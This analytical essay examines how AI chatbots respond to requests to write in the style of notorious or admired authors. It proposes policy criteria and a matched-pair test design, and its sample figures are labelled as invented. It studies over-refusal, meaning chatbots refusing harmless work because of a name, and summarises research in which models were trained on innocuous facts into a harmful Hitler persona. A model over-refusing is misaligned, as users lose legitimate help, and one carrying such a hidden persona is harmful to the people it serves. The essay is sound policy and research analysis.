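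Even neutral prose on a sensitive topic can trigger a refusal. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 subjects. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on topics that China censors. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing passages about abortion pills. OpenAI had announced neither change. Anyone who tested Houellebecq's name in August and Christie's in September could easily have mistaken such a change for an effect of the name.

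### Whether a named voice makes the text more harmful

If a notorious name reliably made a model's text more hateful, that would be a good reason for an input check to consider the name. The best-known evidence is *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023). Ameet Deshpande and colleagues told ChatGPT to speak like each of about 90 people, then had it say something about various groups and individuals. They scored more than half a million responses with an automatic toxicity detector. Depending on the person, toxicity rose to as much as six times its usual level.

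Muhammad Ali's voice was one of those that raised it substantially. Ali taunted his opponents, but he was among the most admired athletes of the twentieth century and would be unlikely to appear on a list of disreputable people. A model can pick up a celebrated person's insults as easily as a villain's opinions, so the study supports caution about voices in general more than it supports a blacklist.

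The study is also a poor guide to style requests today. OpenAI has long since replaced the model it tested. Asking a model to speak as Ali in a conversation invites opinions about real groups, whereas a scene in Céline's style can be about a bus station. An automatic detector reacts to insulting language, so it may score a scene badly even if the scene exposes a bully. The researchers also compared the Ali persona with ChatGPT's ordinary voice. To find out what the name itself added, they would have needed to compare "Muhammad Ali" with a nameless boxer who boasts and taunts in the same way.

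*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, helps to explain how a voice can affect a model's behaviour. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona", that was strongest when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. When they artificially strengthened the pattern, the model gave more harmful answers. Models learn from many villains' speeches, and apparently they keep some general representation of how such people talk.

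The second study suggests that a model can connect facts to a person without being given the name. For *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him, and a filter that searched the training examples for his name would have found nothing. The model still took on Hitler's persona and began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

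Both teams altered the model itself, by retraining it or changing its internal activity. A user who types a name into a chat has far less influence on the model, and its safety training is still in place. These experiments make it plausible that a notorious name could change a text for the worse, but they don't show that this happens in a product people use.

Research on literary imitation has concentrated on quality. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) gives a model a summary of what should happen and tells it to write a new paragraph in the style of a named author, such as the Victorian novelist Charlotte Mary Yonge. Every summary is used with every author, which is close to the design a matched-pair test of names would need. But the experiment measures how well the model captures a style, and writers like Yonge are unlikely to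 trigger any filter.

None of these studies isolates the effect of an author's name in a style request on refusals or harm, and no other published study seems to. The closest work is No Latency's small July 2026 audit, which compared living authors with dead ones, not respected authors with notorious ones.

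## Criteria for a defensible policy, applied to hard cases

The research on authors' names is thin, but a company still has to decide what its chatbot does when someone asks for a page of Houellebecq. This section proposes seven criteria. No company has adopted them as a set, though OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules that resemble some.

1. Replace the author's name with a description of the style. If the answer changes, give a reason that explains why.
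2. Apply the same content limits to despised and admired authors.
3. Judge a text's stance over the whole piece, not by one character's lines.
4. Refuse operational content in any voice.
5. Let a name prompt closer reading, or a question if the request is vague, but don't refuse on safety grounds because of the name alone.
6. Keep a separate rule for authors' rights and attribution, and give it as the reason whenever it is the reason.
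7. If a rule bars only part of a text, write the rest and say what is missing.

### What the name adds

Replacing an author's name with a description of their style helps to show why a chatbot refused a request. Keverenge asked ChatGPT to retell the start of the *Odyssey* as Stephen King might have written it, and ChatGPT refused. Nobody owns Homer's story, and a new version of it is unlikely to hurt anyone. If ChatGPT would write the same opening from a description such as "plain, chatty narration, with dread building under ordinary details", the refusal was most likely meant to protect King's rights, and OpenAI should say so.

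No description perfectly replaces a name, though. A request for a sermon by "a fluent, friendly American preacher" leaves out what made al-Awlaki dangerous, so a chatbot could reasonably write that sermon and refuse one in his voice. If replacing the name with a description changes the answer, the change needs an explanation but doesn't prove a mistake. The explanation is easy to check. If the chatbot refused because al-Awlaki urged violence, it should also refuse the description once the user adds that the preacher urges violence.

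A notorious name can still make a breach more likely, which is a good reason to read the text more carefully. It is less clear that the chatbot should question the user. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models never to ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate it, and asking whether they plan to build the bomb counts as a violation. OpenAI's rule makes sense because a dishonest user would lie and an honest one might feel accused.

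A chatbot can avoid this problem by asking about the text instead of the user. "Something like Céline about the war" could mean a scene, a poem or an essay, and the chatbot needs that detail to write well. It would have the same reason to ask if the user had named Agatha Christie. According to Mowshowitz, under the October 2026 version of the Spec the model should seek clarification when it needs to, and cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request if it can. Often the chatbot could write a short scene instead of asking, and offer to change it.

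Even if the chatbot asks nothing, a second, closer reading blocks some acceptable texts that the first would have passed. A company should measure how many and keep the number small, or it will have partly restored the ban.

### Limits that apply to every author

A page of contempt for Jews does the same harm whether the user named Céline or Agatha Christie, whose early novels contain antisemitic passages. Applying the same limits to every author also means a company doesn't have to rank novelists by how badly they behaved. Such a ranking would require a lot of moral judgment, and OpenAI argued in March 2026 against having its models adjudicate morality at a very broad level.

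Equal limits are hardest to defend for someone like al-Awlaki, who still has violent admirers. A new sermon on charity in his voice, clearly labelled as AI-generated, would probably break no content rule, yet it might lead a listener to his real recordings. If a company found evidence that this was happening, it could justify a narrow exception for people who recruited for violence, though it would still have no reason to restrict Céline.

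The stance criterion exists because stories need villains, and a policy that judged each line separately would keep villains from saying anything objectionable. Courts have considered whole works for much the same reason. But a reader may see one passage without the rest, and a propagandist can add a disclaimer to any text. OpenAI's 2025 Spec treats a recruitment pamphlet for the terrorist group ISIS as a violation even if the model first says it doesn't endorse the group's views. So a reviewer should judge the whole piece but also consider the effect a long passage could have by itself.

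Stance doesn't matter for operational content, because a method works no matter who recites it. This limits writers who want their fiction to be accurate. Frederick Forsyth's thriller *The Day of the Jackal* (1971) explained how an assassin got a British passport in a dead child's name, and criminals used the method for years afterwards. A chatbot following the seven criteria would have left out the procedure, and the novel would have been a little less convincing. Most scenes would lose less, because readers can believe that a forger knows his job without learning how to do it.

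The boundary is also vague, since a general description of a crime can slightly help a criminal. OpenAI's 2025 rule bars "detailed, actionable steps", with no exception for historical or informational questions, but it lets the model give an overview, which leaves novelists a good deal of room.

### Authors' rights and partial answers

Authors' rights need a separate rule because authors can waive them. Stephen King could give a chatbot company permission to imitate him, and the company would have no reason to protect him from imitation. But his permission wouldn't justify publishing instructions for a nerve agent in his voice, because they would endanger other people. Rights can also expire, but a weapon recipe would still be dangerous seventy years after the author's death.

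A user who knows that a refusal is about rights can respond to it, for example by choosing a different author or removing a false byline. In July 2026 users and reporters had to guess the reason for a refusal. Hajdari's headline called ChatGPT's new behaviour a "copyright win", while Keverenge described it as a restriction on the styles of living authors, although Engadget had found that it also covered dead ones.

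A company facing lawsuits has a serious reason to keep quiet about its policy. If OpenAI announced that it refused to imitate King because the result might infringe his copyright, his lawyers could quote the announcement when discussing imitations ChatGPT had already written. The company could reduce that risk by saying that it limits imitation out of respect for authors, whether or not the law requires it. Users would still learn the rule, and the company would concede nothing about infringement.

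Anthropic asks less of its model. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz quotes a passage saying that Claude needn't explain why it declines all or part of a task, but should be open about not helping. If Claude helps, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. Mowshowitz thinks that being open about holding back is a good rule for people too.

It can be sensible for a chatbot not to explain why it left something out. Saying exactly which detail made a weapon recipe too dangerous, for example, would help the user find that detail. But the chatbot can still name the type of content it omitted. OpenAI's 2025 Spec already required this when local law forced a model to omit something the Spec would otherwise allow. The model had to state what kind of information it had removed and why, without revealing the information.

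The same document has a good example of a partial answer. A user wants an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn that asks for someone "fun and active" and excludes white people. The model should write a lively advertisement, leave out the racial exclusion and say that it has done so. The user gets most of what they wanted and can see what changed.

Fiction is harder to divide. If the model removes a narrator's contempt from a scene about contempt, the remaining text may be worthless, and a note disclosing the cut won't improve it. A model allowed to give partial answers could also rewrite permitted material, so it should leave out only what breaks a rule and keep the rest of the user's plot and tone. If too little would remain, a plain refusal is more useful than a sanitized replacement.

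### Where the three positions disagree

The table shows how each position's rule would handle six kinds of request, three of them in two versions, if a company used that rule alone. Hardly anyone would use one alone. Nearly everyone who wants to judge by reputation, or to restrict names only to protect authors, would add some content limits, and the table shows why they would need to.

| Request | Author-based rule | Content-based rule | Rights-based rule |
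|---|---|---|---|
| Bleak scene in Houellebecq's style | Refuse if he is on the list | Write | Depends on whether it protects living authors' styles |
| Lovecraft-style tale without his racism | Refuse if he is on the list | Write | Write |
| Lovecraft-style tale with a racist narrator | Refuse if he is on the list | Write, unless the tale endorses the racism | Write |
| Dictator's speech for a film | Refuse | Write | Write |
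| The same speech as a recruitment post | Refuse | Refuse | No reason to refuse |
| Sexual content involving a minor, citing Nabokov | No reason to refuse | Refuse | No reason to refuse |
| Pastiche of a respected living novelist for a class | Write | Write | Depends on whether it protects living authors' styles |
| The same pastiche for sale under the novelist's name | No reason to refuse | Story acceptable, byline deceptive | Refuse the false name |
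| Weapon instructions in an admired poet's voice | No reason to refuse | Refuse | No reason to refuse |

### A bleak scene and a racist narrator

Suppose a user asks for a page in Houellebecq's style about a lonely civil servant eating a supermarket dinner. Bleakness breaks no rule, and a chatbot that would write the page from the description "flat, sardonic and hopeless" should also write it when the user names Houellebecq. His hostile remarks about Islam, which a supporter of author-based rules might cite, are irrelevant to this request. He was tried in Paris over some of them in 2002 and acquitted, so anyone drawing up a list of authors to restrict would have to decide whether an acquitted man belongs on it.

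Since Houellebecq is alive, a company might refuse in order to protect his style. The seven criteria would allow this if the company gave that reason and treated other living novelists the same way. The reason in Llama's reply to Gallimard, that the scene would be offensive, would be the wrong one. Llama also replaced the whole scene when it needed to leave out a line or two at most.

The American horror writer H.P. Lovecraft was openly racist in his letters and some of his stories, so he is a natural candidate for a list of disreputable authors. But other writers have kept his cosmic dread and rejected his racism. In *The Ballad of Black Tom* (2016), Victor LaValle retold one of Lovecraft's most racist stories, partly from the point of view of a black man in Harlem. A ban on Lovecraft's name would hinder anyone who wanted a chatbot's help with a similar project.

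The racist narrator is a harder case. Lovecraft's narrators often end up mad or dead, so a bad end is weak evidence that a story rejects the narrator's opinions. In *The Shadow over Innsmouth*, the narrator is disgusted by the fishlike people of a decaying port, then discovers that he is descended from them. Many readers take the story to be about the horror of mixed ancestry, and on that reading the plot supports his disgust. A new story could use the same discovery to undermine the narrator. He might spend ten pages listing signs of his immigrant neighbours' degeneracy, then find every one of those signs in portraits of his own respectable grandparents, which makes his evidence look worthless. The chatbot should write that story but decline a version in which the immigrants turn out to be exactly what he said they were.

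OpenAI's written rule doesn't make clear whether the acceptable version is allowed. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI allowed depictions of hateful content "from an objective point of view" in critical, analytical or educational contexts. A racist narrator isn't objective, and a horror story isn't obviously educational, so a model that took the wording literally might refuse. The rule on erotica and gore in the same document does mention artistic contexts. If OpenAI meant to allow hateful characters in fiction, it could have said so in a few words.

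That rule also bars slurs. If a company keeps that ban in fiction, the chatbot can still convey the narrator's contempt through what he notices and how he treats people. It should then say that it left out the slurs, but only after the story ends.

### A dictator's speech, on film and online

A screenwriter asks for a speech in which Mussolini wins over a hostile crowd in 1922. The speech has to be persuasive so that viewers understand why the crowd gives in. An author-based rule would block the request, which might make Mussolini unconvincing in a film about the dangers of fascism.

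The script gives the chatbot ways to show the speech without recommending it. A heckler can disappear from the crowd between shots, or a shopkeeper can start to applaud only after he notices who is watching him. References to 1922 and to particular Italian quarrels also help, because they make the speech less useful to someone who wants to post it today. The chatbot shouldn't insist on these devices if the director wants one unbroken shot of the speaker. It should be more careful if the user wants a long speech with no scene around it, no period detail and an appeal to "young men today".

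Now suppose the user asks the chatbot to remove the stage directions, update the grievances and add a link for joining a group. The chatbot should refuse, even though most of the sentences are the same, because the text would now be an attempt to recruit readers rather than a depiction of a man recruiting a crowd. Purpose matters in a similar way in OpenAI's bomb example, where the model calculates the volume for a user who only asks for it but refuses a user who wants to know how much explosive to buy.

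An output check that receives only the speech might give both versions the same result. The company therefore has to give the check the conversation as well, or rely on the model's own judgement in such cases. The company still can't stop a user who asks only for the film speech and then posts it. A company unwilling to accept this would have to refuse all persuasive speeches by fictional extremists, and a user could still copy a real one from a history book.

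When the chatbot refuses the recruitment post, it can offer to explain how such posts work. OpenAI's response to the ISIS pamphlet outlines the usual techniques, such as promising belonging and urging quick action, and suggests ways for teachers and families to counter them. That would help a screenwriter or a teacher but be of little use to a recruiter.

### Admired names that change nothing

A user asks for a sexual scene involving a minor and points out that Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, one of the most admired novels of the twentieth century, is narrated by a man who abuses a twelve-year-old girl. The chatbot should refuse. OpenAI's 2025 Spec bars sexual content involving minors "whether fictional or real", and this is the only category it prohibits in all circumstances. A model can sometimes translate or edit other disallowed material that a user supplies, but not this material.

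The case shows a limit of judging a piece as a whole. Nabokov's novel condemns its narrator, and a new story might too, but sexual content about a child is still sexual content about a child even if the story condemns the abuser. A text's stance matters only when the policy allows the depiction itself, and the policy doesn't allow any sexual depiction of a child.

A chatbot bound by this rule might not have been able to write *Lolita*, though the novel's reputation rests far more on how the narrator deceives himself and his readers than on sexual detail. People can still read the book, and the chatbot can discuss how Nabokov lets readers see through the narrator. OpenAI allows non-graphic references to abuse in educational settings. When a user asks for a story about a pupil and a teacher having sex, OpenAI suggests that the chatbot refuse and offer a story without sexual detail about the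 psychological, ethical and legal consequences.

The same reasoning applies to a request for chemical weapon instructions in the voice of Emily Dickinson, because quantities and temperatures are just as useful in verse. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI treated disallowed content written backwards, in code or in another language as equivalent to the original, and rhyme obscures the content less than any of those.

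If the user wants a poem, though, the chatbot can probably write a good one. Wilfred Owen's "Dulce et Decorum Est" describes a soldier dying in a gas attack without helping anyone make gas. The chatbot could write about a chemist who can't get the smell out of her coat, then tell the user that it left out the method. If the user replies that they only wanted the method, the chatbot has nothing more to offer.

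A rule based on reputation would give the wrong result for both requests, because Nabokov and Dickinson are admired.

### A novelist's voice in class and in a shop

A teacher asks for two paragraphs in the style of Margaret Atwood so that a class can compare them with two of Atwood's own. The text harms nobody, and nobody will mistake it for her work. Copyright doesn't protect a general style, so even a fairly strict rights-based rule could allow the exercise.

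The looser substitutes that ChatGPT has offered since July 2026 might satisfy someone who wants an entertaining story, but the class needs to examine sentence rhythms and punctuation habits, which the substitutes leave out. A company that wants to protect novelists' sales could allow short imitations and refuse whole novels, because two paragraphs don't compete with a book. A user could still assemble a novel from two-paragraph requests, though the chatbot could detect this if the requests came in one conversation.

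Another user asks for a complete story in Atwood's style, to sell as a newly discovered work by her. Under a content-based rule, the story itself may be harmless, but the false byline can count as deception. A rights-based rule gives a more direct reason to refuse, since the byline would attach Atwood's name to words she didn't write.

The user may not have realised that this is wrong, so the chatbot can start by offering the story without her name and explaining why. If the user says they will add the name themselves, leaving it out no longer helps. The imitation is then the main thing the user needs for the fraud, so the chatbot should decline to write it. It can offer an original story for the user to sell under their own name.

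Most people planning to pass off a forged novel as Atwood's would not tell the model. OpenAI accepts in its 2025 Spec that a model's behaviour is a poor way to control how a text is used afterwards, and says it deals with such misuse mainly at the system level. Online shops are also better placed to stop such a book, because they can see the name on the cover.

### Testing whether the name matters

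A company that adopts these criteria should be able to show that its chatbot follows them. It can do this with a matched-pair test that compares how the chatbot responds when a request names an author and when it uses a description instead.

Suppose researchers write 200 harmless or borderline requests for different scenes and send each one twice in separate chats. One version names an author, and the other describes that author's style. Everything else stays the same, including the language, the date and the version of the chatbot. These are invented results:

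| | Refused with the description | Answered with the description | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused with the name | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| Answered with the name | 3 | 161 | 164 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The chatbot refused 18% of the requests with the name and 6% with the description. The evidence about the name's effect comes from the 30 requests that it refused in one version and answered in the other. The 9 that it refused both ways probably had something else wrong with them, and the 161 that it answered both ways show no effect on refusals.

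If the name made no difference, chance alone should split those 30 about evenly, with roughly 15 refused only with the name and 15 refused only with the description. The actual split was 27 to 3. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, measures how uneven that is:

(27 − 3)² / (27 + 3) = 576 / 30 = 19.2

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. A split at least as uneven as 27 to 3 would happen by chance about once in 100,000 tests. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 17 points.

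The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, so 200 versions of one supermarket dinner wouldn't satisfy it. The researchers should also look at each author separately. If 20 of the 27 requests named Houellebecq, the problem might be limited to requests that name him.

The descriptions need care too. "In the style of an antisemitic French novelist" might cause refusals because of the word "antisemitic", which would hide any effect of Céline's name. "In the style of a lively French novelist" would leave out too much. People who know the novels could write the descriptions, and other readers could judge whether texts produced from the name and from the description seem to be by the same imitator. A third version with the same description and an invented author's name would show whether any name at all makes the chatbot cautious.

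A 12-point effect wouldn't show whether the chatbot was reacting to the authors' reputations or protecting their rights. The researchers could find out by repeating the test with living and dead authors, including admired and notorious ones in each group. If names raised refusals for living authors, whether admired or notorious, but not for dead ones, a rights-based rule would be the more likely cause. If names raised refusals for Céline and Lovecraft but not for Virginia Woolf, the more likely cause would be reputation.

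### Rating the texts as well as the refusals

People also have to rate the 352 texts the chatbot wrote, because counting refusals doesn't show whether those texts broke its rules. A chatbot that answered all 400 messages would show no effect of the name on refusals, but it might have written dozens of texts that broke the rules. The raters should have the policy in front of them but shouldn't know which texts came from requests that named an author. The researchers should remove the author's name wherever the chatbot repeated it, since names can influence both human and machine judges.

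The most useful comparison is among the 161 requests that the chatbot answered both with the name and with the description. If the raters find 4 breaches in the texts written with the name and 3 in those written from the description, the name made little difference to the texts, and the 27 extra refusals are hard to justify on safety grounds. If they find 24 and 3, the name is making the texts worse, and some of the extra refusals probably prevented breaches. The chatbot would still be wrong to refuse because of the name alone, but the company would have good reason to check the texts written with the name more closely.

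Even this comparison leaves out the texts that matter most, the 27 that the chatbot refused to write when the request named the author. It wrote versions of them from the descriptions, and if the raters accept 25 of those, the scenes themselves were probably harmless. The named versions might still have been worse. An outside researcher can't check that, but the developer could turn off the refusals in a closed test, generate the missing texts and have people rate them.

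The raters should also record whether each text is what the user asked for. Otherwise, a scene of friends singing in a park would count as answering a request for Houellebecq, and a company could remove the effect on refusals by training its chatbot to write something pleasant whenever it recognised a difficult name.

The test should also include a separate set of requests that the chatbot ought to refuse, such as requests for weapon instructions. Each should be sent twice, once with an admired author's name and once with only a description. If the chatbot refused 95 of 100 without the name and 80 with it, it would have let through 15 more dangerous requests because of the names. A test using only Houellebecq and Céline would not reveal this problem.
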